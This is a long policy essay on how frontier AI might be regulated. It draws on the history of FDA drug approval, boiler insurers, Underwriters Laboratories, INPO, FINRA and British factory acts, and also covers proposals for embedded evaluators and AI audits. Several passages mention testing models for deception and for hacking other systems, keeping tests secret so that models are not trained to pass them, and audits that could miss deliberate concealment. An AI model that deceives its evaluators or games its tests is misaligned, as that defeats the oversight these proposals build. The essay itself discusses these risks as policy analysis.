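These reports make a regulator less dependent on disasters only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter were within a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were much closer.

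A US House draft bill of June 2026 would require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also protect whistleblowers, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Neither measure quite matches NASA's reporting system. An engineer who wants to report an embarrassing mistake, rather than accuse anyone of wrongdoing, would need a recipient with no power to punish the engineer or the company.

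### Disasters that changed the law and disasters that did not

In an influential 1984 theory, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that awareness of a problem, detailed policy proposals and favourable politics develop more or less independently. A policy has a good chance of being adopted only when all three are present at once, and these "policy windows" soon close. A disaster can make people aware of a problem, but somebody needs to have a proposal ready. The theory fits 1962 well, because Kefauver had already been working on his proposal for three years.

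Birkland's *After Disaster* puts more weight on organised groups. Engineers and seismologists have long pressed for stronger buildings and are ready to use an earthquake to make their case, while for many years no comparable group did the same with hurricanes. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over liability for oil spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

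In 1937 the prepared group included the regulator itself. Carpenter's later history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, documents how the agency's officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence, according to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. The elixir was such an opportunity, and Wallace used the deaths in his report to argue for a power over new drugs that had not been among the FDA's main requests in 1933. That doesn't make the argument a pretext, since Massengill had sold an untested poison and the old law could punish the company only for a misleading name.

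A larger drug disaster had already happened without leading to a new law. In 1930 a toxic additive in Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that many people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of Americans. The victims were mostly poor men, who got less sympathy than sick children taking a prescribed medicine. Congress also had no drug bill pending at the time. It is hard to know which difference mattered more. Radithor and Lash-Lure, two of the products in the Chamber of Horrors, hurt people a few at a time and the bill remained stalled, which suggests that a pending bill was not enough either.

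### What pre-market approval costs

Pre-market approval puts the burden of proof on the seller. A drug company first studies dosing and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals, then runs several phases of trials on people, eventually involving thousands of patients. It sends all the results to the FDA, where a team of experts takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. The FDA continues to monitor the drug after approving it.

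This arrangement can fail in two ways. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims and their doctors may eventually trace the illness to the drug. If it delays a good drug, or if the cost of trials deters a company from developing one, the patients who would have benefited never learn what they missed. Peltzman tried to measure this hidden loss from the 1962 amendments.

From 1951 to 1962 companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 they introduced 16.1. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962:

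$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of new chemical entities in a year, *X* is the volume of prescriptions, *P* is spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of entities that companies had already introduced. *X* and *P* are logarithms of three-year averages, centred two years earlier because development took about that long. In the model, companies develop more drugs when the market is growing and fewer when many drugs already exist. For the period after 1962, it predicts about 41 new entities a year, 25 more than companies introduced.

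A comparison with Britain suggests the same. The United States introduced 13% more new entities than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71.

Peltzman estimated what the missing drugs were worth to buyers, since losing them would not matter if they were useless. He used consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. Each year's new drugs gave buyers an annual surplus of $51.9 million before the amendments and $9.9 million afterwards. Because buyers keep using a drug for years, he treated the $42 million gap as permanent and discounted it at 10 percent a year, which gives a present value of $420 million.

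He then asked whether misleading claims had inflated the earlier figure. If they had, demand for the older drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. Demand hardly changed in four years, which implied that buyers had wasted only about $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them. He finally estimated that consumers lost a net $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

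This result depends on doctors being able to tell within four years whether a drug works. Often they cannot, because many patients recover by themselves or feel better after taking a placebo, which is why researchers run controlled trials. If doctors never discover that a drug is useless, demand for it never falls and the method counts it as valuable. The surplus estimates also depend on how strongly buyers respond to price. Two ways of fitting the demand curve gave answers that differed tenfold, and Peltzman used a value halfway between them.

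Peltzman did compare his results with expert opinions, but they support his case less than he suggests. The American Medical Association's reviewers had doubts about 16 of the 80 new entities they evaluated from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman replies that, measured in dollars, waste took away about the same share of the surplus in both periods. He also left out combinations of existing drugs, which the reviewers criticised extensively. A federal review later judged 1,051 of 3,443 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 ineffective, so the problem Kefauver complained of was not trivial. The article also does not count any safety benefit, such as preventing another thalidomide disaster.

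In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared research in Britain and the United States more closely. They found that it had become much less productive in both countries, but that the fall was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the amendments caused part of the American decline, whereas Peltzman attributed all of it to them.

The economist Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's findings in *Newsweek* in 1973. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) later described a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, but the figure of that size in Peltzman's article is for lost consumer surplus. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* adds newer evidence against delay, finding that the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The manufacturers had still run trials on tens of thousands of volunteers, so the finding supports faster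 approval more than abolishing the approval requirement. Peltzman's evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs is strong, but his evidence that patients were worse off on balance is much weaker.

### Approval for frontier AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The idea is several years old, and *Certified Safe* gives the most detailed version. Under its plan, a company would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each one. The company could release the model only after it passed the tests, and only under stated conditions. The regulator could recall it later.

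*Certified Safe* argues that AI suits approval regulation because developers all follow similar steps and only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. Approval would also require developers to share safety information they now keep to themselves. The paper's main precedent is the FAA, and it notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which the FAA had certified, and it predates the 2025 collision in Washington.

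In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for AI. A drug is a fixed substance whose maker seeks approval for a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model is harder to define as a product because other companies modify it and build it into their own services. Regulators also know roughly what kinds of harm a drug can do, and these mostly affect the person who takes it. The possible harms of frontier AI are deeply uncertain and may spread well beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

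Another gap is in judging effectiveness. Kefauver's amendments let the FDA weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, but AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* points out that nobody agrees on what it would mean for an AI system to be effective. When the institute asked a group of participants whether the country needs an FDA for AI, many answered "No, at least not in that exact form," according to its *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The institute still sees approval as a useful way to make companies produce evidence, and suggests applying it at particular points in the AI supply chain. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) likewise makes separate recommendations for each layer of that chain.

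The point of sale may also be too late to check a model. An unsold drug does little harm, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. For this reason, *Certified Safe* places its first checkpoint before training. It admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable tests for them. An approved model may also change after release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

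Critics mainly object that an FDA for AI would be too slow. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for AI: Is It a Workable Idea?*, an analyst objects that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while an AI model is obsolete in six months, and that only the largest companies could afford to comply. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts a model's life at 10 to 15 months and adds that delaying a general-purpose tool delays all of its uses, including medical ones. Peltzman's findings make delay a serious worry, but it is a stronger argument against copying the FDA's timetable than against requiring evidence before release. As for compliance, a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, at least until cheaper training methods let them build comparable models.

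A regulator would also need staff who can evaluate the evidence. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most people capable of testing frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

Meanwhile, the United States now has something like an approval system, though no statute created it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it shut both models down. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the shutdown lasted from 12 June to 1 July.

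*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than an FDA. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but points out that the FDA must follow a known process and give technical reasons, and that Congress oversees it. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) said it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it covered and whether it was truly voluntary.

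In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would leave the burden of proof with the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that no AI incident in 2026 had caused catastrophic harm. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed twice as many people as the draft's threshold, but no official could have shown a judge beforehand that the risk was foreseeable, because nobody had tested the drug. The draft would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators assess them, and the government's power to have a model suspended would depend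 on how good those tests were.

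## When have industries and professions policed themselves effectively?

According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Some arrangements in which companies pay their own inspectors have worked for more than a century, even though people naturally distrust such inspectors. One of the earliest covered steam boilers on land, which the steamboat inspectors never checked.

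### Boiler insurers and the engineers' code

In 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. If they found a corroded plate or a stuck valve, the owner had to repair it or lose the insurance. Hartford paid for the damage when an insured boiler exploded, so a careless inspector cost the company money. The company also inspected enough boilers to learn which designs failed, and it published accounts of explosions in its magazine.

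Owners could go without insurance, and manufacturers could still build boilers however they liked. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote rules for boilers in 1907 and Ohio in 1911, but the rules differed, so a manufacturer could not count on selling the same boiler in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional society, appointed a committee to write a uniform code and published the code in 1915. The society could not punish violators, but states and cities made the code binding by writing it into law. Many of them let qualified insurance inspectors carry out the required inspections.

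Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though engineers were using higher pressures. The code and the insurers contributed to this decline, as did better steel and welding.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers had a similar stake in electric wiring. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, issued some of the first rules for installing it, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. In 1893 insurers had an electrical engineer, William Merrill, inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tested switches, sockets and wires, and in 1898 it published a list of the products it had approved. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on a National Electrical Code, which cities and states later adopted as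 law.

Manufacturers came to pay for UL's tests, much as AI companies would pay their evaluators under Anthropic's draft. But the insurers relied on the results and lost money when a building burned down. UL's approval would have become worthless if the insurers had stopped trusting it, and a manufacturer gained little by taking a bad switch to a more lenient laboratory.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

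In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979 nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons from incidents like these and inspect one another's plants.

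David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, writes in the L.A. Times that the accident taught the companies that if any one of them performed badly, it would destroy public confidence in all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees made the same point in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

Every couple of years, a team of staff from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators and checking maintenance. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it discloses them at a private annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so an executive whose plant was rated poorly has to face the others. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when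 it sets premiums.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a report blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

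Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also imposed many new rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Neither organisation prevented a near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid. INPO probably had an easier job than an equivalent body for AI would have, because most utilities then had a local monopoly and lost no customers by telling each other about their mistakes.

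### Securities dealers and FINRA

People who want the AI industry to police itself most often cite American securities dealers, whose record is mixed. Stock exchanges already regulated their members when Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Act kept this arrangement but placed it under a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Mercatus Center notes that self-regulation did not yet cover brokers who traded "over the counter", outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these brokers form their own association, which merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

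FINRA is a private non-profit body that regulates about 3,500 firms and 620,000 brokers. It writes the rules, checks compliance, and punishes violations with fines, suspension or expulsion. A firm that deals with the public can hardly operate without belonging to it. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

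William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said that government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But the SEC used its powers more and more. In 1975, after experience had shown gaps in the industry's self-policing, Congress expanded those powers and made more of the self-regulators' rules and punishments subject to federal approval or review (Frazier 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*).

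The main argument for FINRA is that it has expertise and money that a government agency would lack. Cook (2023), defending the system as FINRA's chief executive, told a House committee that Congress had deliberately built on self-regulation instead of relying on a federal agency alone. Thomas notes that Congress has since used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) goes further and credits self-regulation for the success of American capital markets compared with Europe's. That comparison proves little because the two differ in many other ways, including the size of their pension funds and the number of national legal systems.

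There is also good evidence that FINRA and its predecessor policed their members poorly. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to enforce the rules against its own dealers. More recently, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

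In 2020 the advocacy group Better Markets urged the SEC to reject a FINRA rule on repeat offenders, arguing in *Proposed FINRA Rule Insufficient, Fails to Protect Investors* that the harm was too clear to justify such a slow approach. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office criticized a record-low number of enforcement actions in *Warren Raises Concerns About Steep Decline in Enforcement*, and The Wealth Advisor, citing Bloomberg, put the previous year's fines at about half the 2016 level. Fines are an ambiguous measure because they fall both when firms behave better and when the regulator stops looking for violations. FINRA (2026) says it aims to deal with risks before disciplinary action becomes necessary. The figures on repeat offenders are harder to attribute to better behavior or early intervention.

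PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants to keep FINRA. Its briefing paper, *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA’s Systematic Problems* (2026), calls FINRA "worth fixing" but accuses it of ignoring investor protection for decades. From the right, *Reforming FINRA* (Burton, 2017) complains that it is largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public. Neither paper shows that the SEC would do better by examining 3,500 firms itself.

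### Four conditions

The cases have four things in common, though to different degrees.

| | Who shares the losses | Who inspects | Sanction | Government backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | The insurer pays for each explosion | Insurers' inspectors, using a code written by engineers | Loss of insurance | State boiler laws |
| Electrical goods | Fire insurers pay for each fire | UL's engineers | No approval, so buyers may face higher premiums | Electrical codes in state and city law |
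| Nuclear plants | One accident threatens every operator | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Bad ratings, pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums | The NRC can shut a plant |
| Securities | A scandal can frighten investors away from all firms, but some abuses profit the members | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC can overrule FINRA and punish firms itself |

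Four cases are too few to prove that an industry needs all four conditions, but the failures suggest why two of those conditions matter. In the 1990s the securities dealers' association had expertise, strong sanctions and the SEC behind it, but it still tolerated the wide price gaps because its members gained from them at investors' expense. At Peach Bottom, INPO had expertise and an industry that feared another accident, but it could not change the plant's management until the NRC shut the plant.

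### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an AI standards body like FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks, and any company whose model scored above a threshold would count as a frontier lab. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would need to pass them before deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to develop secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. He thinks it could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary. Industry would provide most of the funding.

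Within days, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new regulator would reportedly answer to the SEC. Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but in early December it was still only an idea. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft had praised it, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's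 release.

Critics on the left doubt that a private body can police an industry without a law behind it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), the former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts self-regulation as one part of AI policy but warns against a system that entrenches the leading companies at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, on top of nearly a century of securities regulation, and that AI has no comparable body of law. This objection is serious but not decisive, because UL and the mechanical engineers wrote their standards before governments adopted them. However, the insurers behind those standards could learn from thousands of fires and explosions, while an AI standards body would have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have not happened.

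Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, objects that the Constitution bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body unless public officials keep the final say, and a body that could block a model would have enormous power over a company. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 another court rejected a broader challenge to FINRA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. So such a body is probably legal if the government supervises it closely, but that supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

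Frazier would instead create several small evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the government's cybersecurity agency for hacking risks. The government would still decide whether to suspend a model or fine a company. Frazier concedes that companies might then look for the most lenient evaluator and proposes a common federal minimum standard to limit this. A general-purpose model would presumably still need to satisfy several of these bodies.

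Thomas offers the most detailed design for a single body. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for the staff. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write its own. Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers inside each company who sign off on evaluations, which would give them a professional standing their employer could not take away.

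Of the four conditions, a FINRA for AI would have a fairly good chance of meeting the one on expertise, because an industry-funded body could pay the $1 million or so a year that Thomas estimates a good AI engineer costs. Its sanction would be strong once review became mandatory, but a company could ignore the body while review remained voluntary.

It is less certain that AI companies would share the losses from one company's failure. A disaster caused by one company could bring strict laws on all of them, but much of the harm would fall on outsiders, and a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a rival. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has frightened the industry enough to make it police itself. Thomas expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised, which is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than another. But competitors can also share an interest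 in lax enforcement, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

The backstop depends mainly on politics. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so the SEC, or any new supervisor, would answer to the White House. Thomas therefore wants only the self-regulatory body itself to be able to remove its governors. Making its rules binding would still take an Act of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need Republican votes for either.

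The AI body would also have a security problem that FINRA has never had. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that the body's findings about dangerous models could be national secrets, and that its access to unreleased models from every lab would make it a prime target for spies.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a less formal arrangement, in which each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could then check whether the company followed its safety commitments, and could report incidents. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

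Six independent evaluators from METR now have desks at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can use most of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk evaluators use, but they can't see some information, including customer data, legal advice and, usually, model architecture. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require it to redact passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

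The case for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise long before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

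Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and have its powers. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The security consultant Jacob Krell, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

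METR's staff are experts, and its freedom to publish gives it a sanction, because a damning report would embarrass Anthropic in front of customers and legislators. But this sanction works only while Anthropic allows the evaluators to stay. It also does not protect the rest of the industry from a company that refuses to admit them, and no public authority is obliged to act on METR's findings.

### The White House accord

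The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September sets out four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set common standards, and said it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

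The accord could bring in expert inspectors, but it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company might therefore choose a lenient auditor. A manufacturer of bad switches had less to gain from doing that because UL depended on insurers. The regular meetings could still develop into something like INPO if the companies used them to compare audit results as well as discuss standards.

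The accord is weakest in its penalties and in the government enforcement behind it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The nuclear utilities, by contrast, knew that the NRC could close their plants. AI companies do have some reason to fear the government, since the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June. But because that shutdown was improvised, the companies have little idea which safety failures would lead to another.

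### Designing an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose more demanding audits in their January 2026 paper. Auditors would check a company's safety claims against confidential evidence, including training records, the internal workings of models and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because weak security or poor management can undermine a good model. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

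The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an audit can establish. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to level 2, so even a thorough audit today could miss deliberate concealment.

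To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo, which would presumably benefit from a larger market for audits.

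Financial auditing shows why these safeguards matter. Until 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised themselves, partly through reviews of one another's work. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board, overseen by the SEC, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

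Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also draws on accounting but wants to keep the President away from AI standards by having an independent board write them and private auditors check compliance. His model is the international accounting board, which accountants founded in 1973 and which became independent of the profession in 2001. But by his account, that reform came after the SEC refused to recognise the board's rules, so the board needed a regulator's pressure to become independent, even if a private board may be able to write standards without a regulator.

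The proposal by Brundage and colleagues provides for expertise, a sanction against bad auditors and a backstop, but most of this would need legislation or cooperation from the companies. Illinois will soon require audits by law. The paper also suggests using insurance so that the public does not bear all the losses. Governments would settle whether existing policies cover AI harms, and would require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit cover. An insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would have the same reason to inspect AI companies as Hartford had to inspect boilers. But Hartford could spread its risk over thousands of boilers, while a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might cost more than any insurer could pay. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident either, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability so that companies would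 build the plants.

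## How did workers win protection from the effects of industrial machinery?

Inspectors and insurers can make a boiler safer, but even a machine that works perfectly can harm workers by making their skills less valuable or tying them to long hours in a mill. Britain industrialised first, and its workers waited most of a century for reliable protection.

### The wage record

Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Much of the gain went to profits. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

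Economic historians dispute both early figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects the output figure, which Allen had derived partly from Crafts's earlier work. The wage figure depends on whose data one accepts.

| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein (the figure Allen quotes) | 12% |
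| Real wages, Allen's own series | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

On Clark's figures there was no pause at all. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds them convincing, and both conclude that living standards lagged behind output. They disagree about who got the difference. Labour's share of national income is

$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

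where *w* is the money wage, *p* is the price of everything the country produces, and *Y/L* is output per worker. Allen had no good annual series for *p*, so he used the price of what workers bought. The two prices drifted apart, because workers spent much of their pay on food while British mills sold cotton cloth that kept getting cheaper. Using a newer series for *p*, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Allen has it falling to 44 percent. Profits did grow in Crafts's figures, from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

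Crafts also thinks slow wage growth was a fairly good result, given that population growth roughly tripled after 1770. In earlier times, an increase on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

Handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, fared worse than national averages suggest. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence a week in 1806, about twice a factory worker's pay, but only 99 pence in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but their own numbers suggest that it came too late to explain most of this fall, since Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had more than doubled since 1788, after spinning machines made yarn cheap. This overcrowding probably caused much of the early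 fall in pay, and the power loom later destroyed the trade. The weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament, which held an inquiry in 1835 but rejected a bill to set minimum rates of pay.

### Laws without inspectors, and then with them

Parliament did more for children in the mills. The elder Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner, promoted the *Factory Act 1802*. It limited apprentices, many of them orphans or paupers, to 12 hours' work a day and phased out their night work. Local magistrates had to appoint two visitors for the mills, normally a magistrate and a clergyman, and an owner who broke the law risked a fine of £2 to £5. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* reports that many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments declined and the visitors rarely reported. Peel was one of the few owners who kept registering with the magistrates.

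In 1819 Peel and the reforming mill owner Robert Owen got Parliament to bar cotton mills from employing children under nine and to limit those under 16 to 12 hours a day. This law had no dedicated officials to enforce it either.

By the early 1830s workers' committees in the northern mill towns were campaigning for a ten-hour day, led by Richard Oastler, a Tory land steward who compared the mill children to slaves. The adult workers hoped that limiting children to ten hours would force the mills to close for the day, so that adults could go home too. Many mill owners replied that with shorter hours, foreign competition would ruin them, and they persuaded the government to set up a royal commission. It recommended shorter hours for young children only, so that mills could employ them in relays and keep adults at work as long as before. It also proposed paid inspectors, an idea some of the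 larger owners supported.

Parliament largely followed this advice in the *Factories Act 1833*. Section 17 says that owners had evaded the earlier laws partly because there were no officers "whose special Duty it was to enforce their Execution", and it created posts for four inspectors. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath, make binding rules and try offenders themselves. The Act barred children under nine from working in the textile mills it covered, except silk mills. Most children under 13 could work at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, though the limit did not apply to the oldest of them for the first 30 months.

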